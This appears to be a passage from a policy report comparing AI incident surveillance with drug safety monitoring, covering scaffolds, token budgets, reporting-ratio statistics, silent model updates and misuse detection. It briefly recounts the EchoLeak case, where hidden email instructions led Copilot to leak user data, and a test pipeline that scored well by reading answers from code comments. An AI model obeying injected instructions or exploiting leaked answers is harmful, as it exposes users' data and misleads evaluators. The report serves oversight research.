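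The AgentFlow work compared existing scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. Riegler and colleagues report that, with the model held fixed, success rates ranged from about 20% to 80% across the scaffolds on a public ranking. AgentFlow's own design reached 84.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. The same method, using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, found ten previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser, two of them critical, in a search that ran for seven days on 192 graphics processors.

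The fourfold range depends on how bad the worst scaffold was, so it does not by itself show that a good scaffold could turn a mediocre model into an excellent one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives narrower ranges for individual models on the same type of test.

| Model | Lowest score and its scaffold | Highest score and its scaffold |
|---|---|---|
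| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0%, Claude Code | 76.4%, Meta-Harness |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4%, Gemini CLI | 80.2%, TongAgents |
| GPT-5 | 33.9%, Mini-SWE-Agent | 49.6%, Codex CLI |

The most useful comparison for judging what might happen after release is with the developer's own scaffold. Anthropic's model scored about 20 points higher with another party's scaffold than with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's model showed a similar gain over Google's Gemini CLI. GPT-5 scored highest with OpenAI's own Codex CLI. A developer may have a better scaffold for its internal tests than the one it sells.

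Software can now do much of the work of improving a scaffold. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes an automated search that raised the score on a set of software repair tasks from 67.6% to 79.2% by repeatedly changing the scaffold's code. These validation tasks guided the search, so the improvement on new tasks may be smaller. Across several tests, hand-designed scaffolds scored lower and cost two to three times as much to run.

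No scaffold is best for every model. On *CheckerBench* (2026), where agents write programs that detect faults in other programs, Kimi-K3 succeeded on 38.7% of tasks with the OpenCode scaffold and 24.3% with Hermes Agent. OpenCode had the highest average across all models, but GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.2 did best with Claude Code. A tester who picks the scaffold with the best reputation can therefore underestimate a particular model.

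Stronger models may get less from a scaffold, because they can do more of the work without it. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had AI models look for security flaws in a widely available program whose flaws were not yet public, so the models could not have read about them. Each model first got a minimal prompt, then a detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions call one another. The score was the number of flaws found, with more weight given to serious ones.

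| Model | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model | 86% |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-sized open-weight model | 36% |
| Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, a leading model | 2%, within the variation between runs |

AISI found the opposite for larger token budgets, which helped newer models more. A strong model can work out what a prompt and a map would tell it by reading the code itself, whereas a larger budget gives it more time to use the abilities it has. That would explain the difference, though nobody has tested the two together on the same tasks. It also can't be the full explanation, since Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were leading models too and gained about 20 points on TerminalBench from better scaffolds. Galea Curmi and Wilde changed only the information the agent received, while the TerminalBench scaffolds could differ in every respect.

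### Whether the gain belongs to the model or the scaffold

When a scaffold makes a model look four times as capable, the added ability may come from the scaffold rather than the model. It came almost entirely from the scaffold in an experiment by Riegler and colleagues, who planted nine flaws, each of a different type, in a program of about 550 lines. They searched the program with a pipeline built around copies of a model with 1.2 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. The pipeline also included software that looked for suspicious patterns in the code, handwritten inputs likely to crash a faulty program, and a standard tool for detecting memory errors. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

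Then they switched off the pattern search, the handwritten inputs and a step that tidied up the labels on the findings. The model now found two of the nine flaws if pointing to the right line of code counted as a discovery, and none if it had to write an input that made the program fail. Some of the inputs it proposed were just placeholder text. Ordinary software had done nearly everything in the full pipeline. The patterns and handwritten inputs accounted for seven of the flaws, and another component had also found the only flaw credited to the model.

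Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of nine is weak evidence. They revised the pipeline through five versions while testing it against the same nine flaws, and an early version scored 100% because it was reading the answers in the program's comments. They argue that the difference between the two configurations is still meaningful, since no adjustment to the pipeline could have helped a model working without it. That is true of the low score, but the adjustments did raise the high score, so the difference is probably larger than it would be on an unfamiliar program.

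With a more capable model, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose two models and two scaffolds produce these invented scores:

| | Basic scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 30 |
| Stronger model | 40 | 80 |

Replacing both the weaker model and the basic scaffold adds 70 points. Changing the scaffold first adds 20 points, and the stronger model then adds 50. Changing the model first adds 30, and the scaffold then adds 40. The scaffold's share is 20 or 40 points depending on the order, and further testing can't show which is right. Pharmacologists have the same difficulty with τ, the measure of how effectively a drug produces a response, because it depends on both the drug and the tissue.

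People deciding what to restrict may find it more practical to ask what would happen if one part were missing. Removing the small model from Riegler's pipeline would have changed very little, so keeping that model away from attackers would have protected nobody. An agent that completes 84% of varied command-line tasks would be useless without a language model, but it might do nearly as well with a different one. If so, withdrawing the first model would leave the scaffold dangerous. This is one reason some researchers want whoever assembles a system to assess it.

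### When the weights do change

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly it belongs outside this comparison, but it accounts for a large part of the early evidence. Among the techniques for which Davidson and colleagues could estimate a gain, only three needed no fine-tuning: putting solved examples in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and running the model as an agent. Quoting their figures as proof of how much a fixed model can grow therefore mixes gains from changing the weights with gains made while the weights stay the same.

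A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to fine-tune it for customers but can hardly stop them from writing better prompts, so it matters how much of the model's improvement comes from fine-tuning and how much from prompting. Fine-tuning doesn't always add much. For example, gpt-oss hardly improved in cybersecurity when OpenAI fine-tuned it.

Weights can also change while a product's name stays the same. Anthropic gave AISI two successive checkpoints of Mythos Preview (copies of the weights from different points in its development). The earlier one completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported in May 2026 that the newer one had done so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone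 who compared these results by name alone would wrongly conclude that the model's capabilities had grown while its weights stayed the same.

### Whether the growth levels off

Nobody has yet found the point at which more tokens stop helping most models on AISI's cyber tasks. The models reached that point within the ordinary budget in medical conversations. Researchers disagree about what a flattening curve means in cases between these two.

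Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers one reason why some curves flatten and others don't. Let *N* be the amount of computing that a model rarely exceeds on any one practice task during training. Some models improve with extra computing only up to *N*, while others keep improving beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were of the first type and that companies began to achieve the second only in the past year, perhaps just in some fields. The timing fits AISI's observation that long budgets began to improve results in November 2025.

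Tillman proposes measuring a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the number of tokens at which a model stops improving, divided by *N*. If *N* is 100,000 tokens and the model improves until it has used 2 million, its ceiling is 20. The slope compares the improvement beyond *N* with the trend below it. A developer that knew both could estimate how much its model would gain from larger token budgets after release. Outsiders can't make this estimate because companies don't publish *N*.

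METR thinks agents usually run out of useful things to do sooner than people. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) drew the curves of score against spending as flattening earlier for agents than for humans on most current tasks, but added that this could change. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) gives an example from a study of AI agents that train other models. One type of agent used about 2 to 9 times as many tokens as another. The extra tokens helped when the trained model was meant to solve school mathematics or simple programming problems, with most of the benefit coming early. On competition mathematics they soon stopped helping, because the agent kept refining its initial strategy when it needed a better one.

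Cases of people expecting a plateau too soon are well documented. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr, 2026) describes the first results from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks. The researchers were sure the tasks were far too hard for the models of the time and that the curves "would quickly bend". Scores even seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but with more data the line kept rising.

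A plateau can be defined precisely enough to check. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

*g* = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

Here, *g* is the improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and growth counts as weak if *g* is below 1. AISI's illustration of a rise from 5% to 30% corresponds to a *g* of about 18. If a model instead scored 29.9% at 25 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, *g* would be about 0.3, and its growth would count as weak.

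A flat curve can have several causes. Mythos Preview levelled off on the network attack when it was already completing most of the steps, so its score had little room to rise. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all the failed attempts ended because the model kept repeating the same answers, with plenty of tokens left. A scaffold that pushed it towards a different approach might have made the curve rise again. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and describe their results as a lower bound.

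The evidence for a real limit would be stronger if the curve stayed flat when independent teams tried very different scaffolds on tasks that other models can solve. Combining models is another check. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 configurations on their production program. Together, these found 265 confirmed security flaws, but the best configuration found only about 60% of them in two runs. One in seven was found by only one model. An attacker can switch to a second model when the first has levelled off.

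These checks are expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations of leading models now take hundreds of millions of tokens, and presents a tool that ends a test early once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The tool saves money on tasks where the answer is already clear, but it can't show what would have happened at ten times the budget, so AISI is also trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

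Published research is of limited help in tracing growth over time because few papers describe their settings. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined thousands of papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science in *Frontier Lag*. Of the full articles about reasoning models, 21% reported whether reasoning was switched on, and only 18% of full articles gave the date of the test. If a model scores 50% in one paper and 70% in a later one, readers often can't tell whether researchers found a better way to use the same weights, ran a newer version, or allowed the model more time.

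## Whether reports about differently equipped models can be added together

Incident reports about AI models, like research papers about them, can leave out the model's scaffold, tools and token budget. If a report gives just the model's name, a regulator can only add it to all the other reports under that name. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that people's experiences of AI are similar enough to count together. If they are not, the arithmetic that drug regulators use to find signals can go wrong.

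### How regulators compute a signal

Since adverse event reports don't show how many people took a drug without harm, regulators compare the reports about one drug with the reports about others, a method called disproportionality analysis. If liver failure makes up 2% of the reports about one drug and 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs, they have a reason to look more closely at that drug.

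Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, presented a simple form of it, which they developed on the Yellow Card database of British reports. They sort all the reports into four groups:

| | Reports of the harm | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio is then

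PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

In the liver example, the PRR is 2% divided by 0.5%, or 4. A PRR of 1 means that the harm is as common among the drug's reports as among those for other drugs. For a signal, Evans and colleagues required at least three reports of the harm with the drug, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from those expected if the drug and the harm were unrelated, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more less than 5% of the time. These limits are conventions, and *Data Mining in Drug Safety* found that researchers had used PRR thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 2.

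Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs that had drawn many reports, and it produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about and 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. Staff could set most of the signals aside because they had a list of each drug's known reactions. An AI regulator would first have to compile an equivalent list.

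A PRR can't show how common a harm is among users or whether the product caused it. It can also change while the harm stays the same. Suppose a news story about a privacy leak prompts enough reports of the leak to double one product's total. Every other harm's share of that product's reports halves, and so does its PRR, although just as many people are suffering from it.

A harm that increases equally for every product leaves all the PRRs at 1. This is probably a minor problem for drugs, since different molecules seldom acquire the same new harm at the same time. But a new prompting technique may work on most leading AI models at once. Regulators would then have to track the number of reports over time, because comparing the models would not reveal the increase.

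### A signal that depends on the scaffold

In this invented example, a database holds a million reports about AI models, 100,000 of them about model M. Forty of the reports about M describe harm X, such as an agent deleting files it should have kept. The 900,000 reports about other models include 360 of harm X. One scaffold, S, appears in 1,000 of the reports about M, including 30 of the 40 that describe harm X.

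| Product whose reports the regulator counts | All reports | Reports of harm X | Calculation | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, however equipped | 100,000 | 40 | (40/100,000) / (360/900,000) | 1 |
| M with scaffold S | 1,000 | 30 | (30/1,000) / (370/999,000) | 81 |
| M without scaffold S | 99,000 | 10 | (10/99,000) / (390/901,000) | 0.23 |

A regulator who counts the million reports by model finds nothing unusual about M. Counting M with scaffold S as a separate product in the same reports gives a PRR of 81 and a chi-squared value of about 2,190, far above the usual limits. The regulator can do this second calculation only if the reports name the scaffold.

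In this example, M is unusually safe without S, which helps to hide the problem. The signal could still disappear if M without S were only average. Harm X would then account for about 40 of the 99,000 reports without the scaffold, so M would have 70 cases in all and a PRR of 1.75, still below the signal threshold of 2.

The regulator also needs to know how common harm X is in reports about scaffold S with other models. If it makes up 3% of those reports too, everyone who uses S needs a warning. If it is rare there, the danger comes from the combination, and people could avoid it by changing either the model or the scaffold. Reports therefore have to name both, even if only one of them turns out to cause the harm.

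### Old reports can hide a new technique

Suppose M receives 10,000 reports a month, and 4 of them are of harm X, the same share as for other models. A year after M's release, somebody publishes a technique that raises M's share to 20 in 10,000. The PRR for the next month's reports is 5. But a regulator who counts all reports since the release has 68 cases in 130,000, and a PRR of only 1.3.

If *n* months of reports came before the technique, and the technique multiplies the harm's share by *r*, then *k* months later the PRR for all reports to date is (*n* + *rk*)/(*n* + *k*), as long as M receives the same number of reports each month and nothing changes for other models. The PRR reaches 2 when *k* = *n*/(*r* − 2). With *n* = 12 and *r* = 5, that takes four months. With two years of earlier reports it would take eight months, so a long safe record delays the signal. If the technique only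 doubled the harm's share, the PRR would approach 2 without reaching it.

Regulators can avoid this by calculating the PRR for recent reports only. This is sometimes necessary for drugs too, as it was for loperamide when people began taking very high doses decades after its approval. But a short period contains few reports, and nobody knows in advance when a new technique will appear. Regulators would have to repeat the calculation for periods of several lengths, using the date of each incident rather than the date of the report, which may be much later.

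### The cost of dividing the reports

Counting every kind of setup separately would leave too few reports about each one. Ten models, 20 scaffolds, five sets of tools, three levels of permission and four ranges of token budget make 12,000 combinations. A million reports spread evenly would give each combination about 83.

Suppose harm X makes up 3% of the reports about one combination, the same share as for M with S. Among 83 reports, that is 2.5 cases on average, so more than half the time the combination would fall short of the three-case minimum. The regulator would also get more false alarms. If staff checked every combination for 1,000 kinds of harm, each normally as common as harm X, chance alone would produce about 70 false signals. In practice, most people would use a few popular combinations, which would have enough reports, while the rare ones would have fewer than 83.

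Statisticians can reduce the false alarms by giving less weight to small counts. A simple way is to add 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of cases before dividing them. If there are three cases and chance would produce 0.033, the ratio is 90, which the adjustment cuts to 6.6. For M with S, which has 30 cases and an expected 0.4, the ratio falls only from 75 to 34. The adjustment can't supply the missing reports about rare combinations.

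It is better to record the details and then group the reports in several ways, because analysts can combine detailed reports later but can't divide reports that lack the details. An analyst could first count every report that involves scaffold S, whatever the tools and permissions, and examine smaller groups if something looked wrong. Analysts could also group tasks by a shared function, as Kellogg and colleagues propose for hospitals. Each additional grouping, though, produces more chance signals for staff to check.

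Nobody has yet shown which groupings suit AI. A grouping works only if a failure in one setup often recurs in the group's other setups. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 23 experts on how to report security incidents that involve AI agents. One open research question they list is how to determine whether an incident in one system is likely to occur in others.

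### Brand names and batch numbers

Drug regulators already need more than the name of the active substance when a report concerns a biological medicine. Small changes in how a company makes such a medicine can affect its safety, as happened with Eprex. According to *Biosimilars 101*, only three drugs of that type were on the European market when cases of harm began to rise, yet finding the one responsible was still slow and difficult. Many more are on sale now, and companies sell one copy of epoetin alfa under three brand names.

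EU rules now require member states to make sure that reports identify biological medicines by brand name and batch number. The British regulator, the MHRA, uses similar wording in its *Consultation document* on copies of biological medicines. Doctors and pharmacists usually report the brand name but not the batch number. *Biosimilars in Oncology* cites Dutch data in which 76% of reports about one large class of biological medicines had a traceable brand name and only 5% had a batch number.

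The packages carry the batch number, but some products' barcodes don't, so a scanner can't copy it into the patient's record. Two industry groups quoted in PharmTech's *Pharmacovigilance biologics under scrutiny* pointed out that the person reporting may not know the number. Companies that wrote back to ask seldom got an answer. Sometimes a hospital had run short of the original brand and given the patient a copy without the prescriber's knowledge.

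Like prescribers, people who report AI incidents will often see a product's name but not the version behind it. But AI companies have an advantage over drug companies, because their software could automatically attach the exact version to every conversation. They would then have to keep track of their versions and tell regulators when something changes.

### When a model changes and its name does not

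*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much companies reveal about changes to models already in use. It defines a silent update as a change that affects users without a public notice linking it to a named version and a date. The change may be to the weights, the safety filters, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the rules that determine which model answers a request.

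Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models for use in other firms' software, and seven hosts, which run models for customers. The scorecard had 29 questions about things such as version names, lists of changes, and whether an outsider could link a published safety test to the model in use. They relied on public documents and ordinary customer access, and used archived web pages to check earlier practice. The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

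| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Puts a date or version number in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of changes | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in how existing models behave | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Identifies the exact version behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |
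| Lets outsiders confirm that the model in use is the one in the safety tests | 0 of 9 |

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while releasing ten documented versions of the model behind it. A database that recorded only the name would have combined reports about all ten. Because DeepSeek announced its releases, an analyst who knew the date of an incident could work out the version, which isn't possible when a company changes a model without announcing it.

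Reports also need to name the host. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own service does not apply. Together AI and Groq both host the same gpt-oss-120b weights, but of the two, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision it uses, which can affect a model's answers. Replicate labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so any alteration changes the code. This is the closest thing in the study to a batch number, and it shows that a company can offer one.

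The study measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how many silent updates they made. A company with poor documentation may have changed very little. One person did all the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence behind it. Still, the result matters for surveillance because outsiders can't sort reports by version if they can't find out the version.

Abraham and Bucknall want companies to disclose changes to system prompts, filters, tools and computing budgets within a fixed period, even when the weights stay the same. Regulators could then check whether reports of a harm began to rise after a particular change.

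### What a report should contain

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that every report should give the exact versions of the model and the system, partly so that investigators can group incidents with the same source. They also want reports to list the tools, their versions and what each one allowed the agent to do.

Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. An agent may have access to ten tools and use two, or be free to act alone but wait for a person's approval. A report that lists only the available tools would link the incident to eight tools the agent didn't use.

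Neither group lists the token budget separately, although an investigator could count the tokens used from complete logs. It should probably be listed, because a larger budget lets the same model complete much longer tasks, as AISI found in cybersecurity. The following table adds the budget to the two groups' proposals. The last column is partly inferred from who controls each part.

| Information | Who can supply it |
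|---|---|
| Exact model version, host and safety filters | The developer or host |
| Scaffold, its version and its instructions to the model | Whoever built the scaffold |
| Tools available, tools used, and their versions | The scaffold's builder, from its logs; the user, for software on the user's own computer |
| Permissions, and whether a person approved the action | The user or employer who granted them; the logs |
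| Token limit and tokens used | Whoever set the limit; the host, which can count the tokens |

No single person has all of this, but users don't need to understand most of it to report an incident. When OpenAI's customers send feedback, they can include a conversation number so the company can find the matching records. A reporting system could work the same way, with users describing the harm and companies adding the technical details. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no host has records, so the only ones available are those that person kept.

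Companies would have to keep their records long enough to trace a harm to a particular setup. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. If someone notices a harm after three months, it might be impossible to tell which setup was involved.

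Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal a user's confidential data. Microsoft corrected the flaw, called EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's scaffold had failed to block the instructions and that the model had followed them. But they couldn't tell how the scaffold's defences worked, or whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own. An analyst therefore couldn't know whether to group the case with those from other products that use the same model or with those from products that have similar defences.

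### What current schemes collect

The public databases have few of these details. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their cases from news articles. According to Ezell and colleagues, the entries lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. The databases are useful for following broad trends, such as which industries have the most incidents, but an analyst could not use them to find the problem with scaffold S.

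*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposal for reports that countries could exchange. The proposal has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. According to Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, the criteria cover whether one model or several interacting models were involved, what the task was, and how much the system did by itself. Perset and colleagues accept that governments may need further guidelines to get details from the companies that hold them.

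The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A draft of the form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has spaces for the system's name, model, serial number, software version and "Lot/batch number", but not for its scaffold, tools, permissions or token budget. A company could describe these in the box for what went wrong, but software can't easily count facts that each company words differently. The form has separate spaces for the dates of the incident and the report, which would help readers account for techniques that appear after release.

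The European Commission also published an incident-reporting form for the most powerful general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The form accompanies a code of practice, a draft of which required companies to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse its causes. Such an investigation can explain a single incident well, but to add incidents together, regulators also need the same few facts about each one, recorded in the same way.

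The EU AI Act's rules on logs leave a similar gap. They require high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify any entries for tool calls or for tasks that one agent passes to another. They prefer fixed categories to written accounts in standard reports, because written accounts can reveal private information. The categories must be broad enough that each contains many reports, since an unusual combination of model, scaffold and tools could identify the company involved. Investigators could keep the full details, which they need to find a signal like the one for scaffold S, while the public receives only the broader counts.

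## What surveillance can see when users hide what they are doing

AI incident reporting forms depend on people to fill them in. Drug regulators can often count on patients and doctors to report harm, because the person a medicine harms is normally the person who took it. The patient who fell ill on Veozah had every reason to describe the symptoms honestly, and the prescriber needed to know the cause to choose a treatment.

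Someone who uses an AI model to commit a crime has good reason to hide it, and the victim may know very little about what happened.

### Victims who can't name the product

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts in Russia that had been promoting the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a website full of copied and misattributed academic work. One author listed there didn't know the site was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her. She could now complain about the website, but she probably couldn't have told a regulator which AI model its operators had used.

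Even people who work for an influence operation may not know who is behind it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that recruited staff in Latin America. OpenAI concluded that the staff did their research in good faith, unaware that Russian operatives were behind the centre.

When users hide their use of AI, a database can receive far fewer usable reports of harm, as an example with invented percentages illustrates. Suppose 80% of the patients a drug harms notice the harm, half of those suspect the drug, and a fifth of those report it. Then 8% of cases reach the regulator, and about 38 cases would produce the three reports that drug regulators commonly require for a signal. Suppose the victims of an AI-assisted fraud are just as likely to notice the harm, and just as likely to report it once they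 suspect AI, but only 5% of those who notice suspect AI, and a tenth of the reports name the right model. Then 0.08% of cases produce a usable report, and it would take about 3,750 cases to produce three.

### How drug safety counts hidden misuse

People who misuse prescription drugs often hide it too, so American researchers built a separate system to count them. RADARS (Researched Abuse, Diversion and Addiction-Related Surveillance) began in 2002 at Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. Denver Health, a public hospital authority, took it over in 2006, according to a presentation by Dart (2008).

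The part of RADARS that most resembles adverse event reporting uses poison centres, which advise people by telephone after a poisoning or overdose. UCSF's *Surveillance of the RADARS System by Poison Control Centers* describes a network of 50 of the 57 US centres that report cases weekly. A case is any intentional exposure to a drug that RADARS tracks, so the count includes suicide attempts as well as misuse for pleasure. The participating centres covered 92% of the US population in 2017 (Tennessee Poison Center, 2017).

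Rocky Mountain Poison & Drug Safety's *RADARS® System* explains that the system combines several sources because no single one gives complete and representative information. RADARS System's *Annual Meetings* lists six current programmes. The table groups five of them by where their information comes from, and its last column is an inference from their design. In the sixth, researchers question participants directly.

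| Programme | Source of information | Whom it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Center | Calls about intentional exposures | People who need no help, or who die before anyone calls |
| Opioid Treatment; Survey of Key Informants' Patients | People in treatment for opioid problems | People who don't seek treatment |
| Drug Diversion | Investigators who trace medicines into illegal trade | Sellers whom nobody investigates |
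| Survey of Non-Medical Use of Prescription Drugs | Members of the public | People who don't answer, or don't admit what they did |

RADARS can show whether misuse of a drug is rising and whether a countermeasure worked. The RADARS System lists assessments of abuse-deterrent pills among the uses of its data. Poison-centre figures showed serious loperamide cases falling after 2017. RADARS can't give the true number of people who misuse a drug, because each programme reaches only some of them. It also depends on drug manufacturers, who subscribe to its data and have a commercial interest in the findings.

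These programmes work because the person misusing the drug is usually also the person in danger. Someone who has overdosed wants treatment, and poison centre staff can give better advice if they know what the caller took. A fraudster who uses AI to rob other people never has a similar reason to tell the truth.

Anonymous surveys would make it safer to admit AI misuse, but they measure rare behaviour poorly. Suppose one person in 100,000 has used AI to break into a network. A survey of 30,000 people would include 0.3 of them on average. If one respondent in 1,000 ticks the wrong box by accident or as a joke, the survey would produce 30 false confessions, a hundred times the true number.

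### A list of drugs that keeps growing

The EU Early Warning System monitors new psychoactive substances, a group of drugs that keeps changing. Chemists make many of them by altering known drugs, often to get around drug laws. When a forensic laboratory in a member state identifies a substance that nobody has reported in Europe before, the country notifies the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), which informs the other member states. The agency can then assess the risks, and the EU can ban the substance.

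The agency was monitoring 1,050 such substances by June 2026, 50 of which first appeared in Europe in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU Drugs Agency worried about spread of new synthetic molecules*. Those 50 amount to about one new substance a week, as Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe* notes, and some are potent synthetic opioids.

Lorraine Nolan, the agency's director, warned in a statement published by NordAN that people may be taking high-potency drugs "often without knowing it". A laboratory can still identify the molecule if it gets a sample. Each altered molecule then has its own entry, so laboratories elsewhere know what to look for and doctors can learn what may be poisoning their patients. Giving each altered molecule its own entry also answers Carpenter and Ezell's question about when a changed product becomes a new one, at least for chemicals.

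Surveillance depends on which samples reach a laboratory. EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2026) bases its account of the market on seizures and first detections. A seizure shows that a substance is in circulation, but not how many people take it or how many it harms. A substance may be first detected long after it is first sold. The figure of 50 also depends on how hard laboratories looked, so it could fall because chemists had slowed down or because police had sent in fewer samples.

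An AI version could collect the scaffolds and altered models that people publish, test what each one adds, and warn developers and defenders. It would find some important cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that anyone can now download attack software that reproduces much of the scaffolding a suspected state-sponsored group was using in 2025. But it would miss scaffolds that attackers build at home and never share. Police have a chance to seize illegal drugs because the drugs have to travel to their buyers. Investigators would also have no equivalent of a chemical test, since they can rarely tell which model produced the text or code a victim receives. The collection would also have to keep up with far more than one new item a week.

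### What AI companies can see

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record every request, what the model answered and which tools it called, whereas a drug company doesn't learn when or why someone takes one of its tablets. The AI company's record is much more detailed than any drug regulator's, and it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report.

Companies search these records partly by machine. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check requests and answers for signs of harm. In 2025, Anthropic described using other tools to summarise large volumes of conversations and find patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also follow up tips from intelligence partners and information published elsewhere.

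Software can't identify misuse on its own, because misuse is rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are part of a crime. A classifier that catches 99% of the criminal conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 990 criminal conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Even an expert would find some requests hard to judge. For example, a request to look for weaknesses in a network may come from an attacker or from the staff who protect it.

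Still, people who hide an operation from the public may describe it in detail to the software that helps them run it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in Cambodia in which workers had ChatGPT write daily reports on how much money they might get from each victim. In isolated cases, users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help editing status reports on secret campaigns against critics of the government. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation whose members revealed their precautions in work reports that they had ChatGPT polish.

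Companies can also discover victims who don't yet know about an attack. Anthropic found a group, apparently Russian spies, that had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group took over some hotels' guest internet service and used it to reach people connected with Ukraine. A guest whose phone was infected could hardly have reported this as an AI incident, but Anthropic could see that its model had helped build and run the group's tools.

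*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses the largest published set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It uses a standard catalogue of attack techniques to classify what each user did. About two-thirds had used the model to develop malicious software. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

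Guru and colleagues scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. One espionage group scored 100 although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built a scaffold that let the model carry out most of an attack by itself. The catalogue has no entry for that, so a reporting form based on it would have made the group look ordinary.

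### Why the cases don't give a rate

These reports can't show what share of users misuse the model, and nobody knows how many cases Anthropic missed. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report aren't typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues also left out many banned accounts, because they needed enough detail about each user's techniques.

A trend in detected cases is hard to interpret too. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They think attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could in principle explain all of it. Let *π* be the true share of higher-risk users among everyone who misuses the model, *h* the chance that the company detects a higher-risk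 user, and *l* the chance that it detects a lower-risk one. The share among detected users is then

*πh* / [*πh* + (1 − *π*)*l*]

Suppose 40% of users are higher-risk throughout (*π*), and the company detects 10% of lower-risk users (*l*). If it detects 7.5% of higher-risk users (*h*), they make up 33% of the detected cases. If its methods improve and *h* rises to 19%, they make up 56%, even though the users haven't changed. The detected users' activities also shifted towards work inside networks they had already entered. This is some evidence that improved detection isn't the explanation, but better detection of dangerous users would produce that shift as well.

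Finding no cases is just as ambiguous. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period its September report covers. These models' stronger safeguards may be the reason, but so could limited access to some of the models or a failure to detect misuse.

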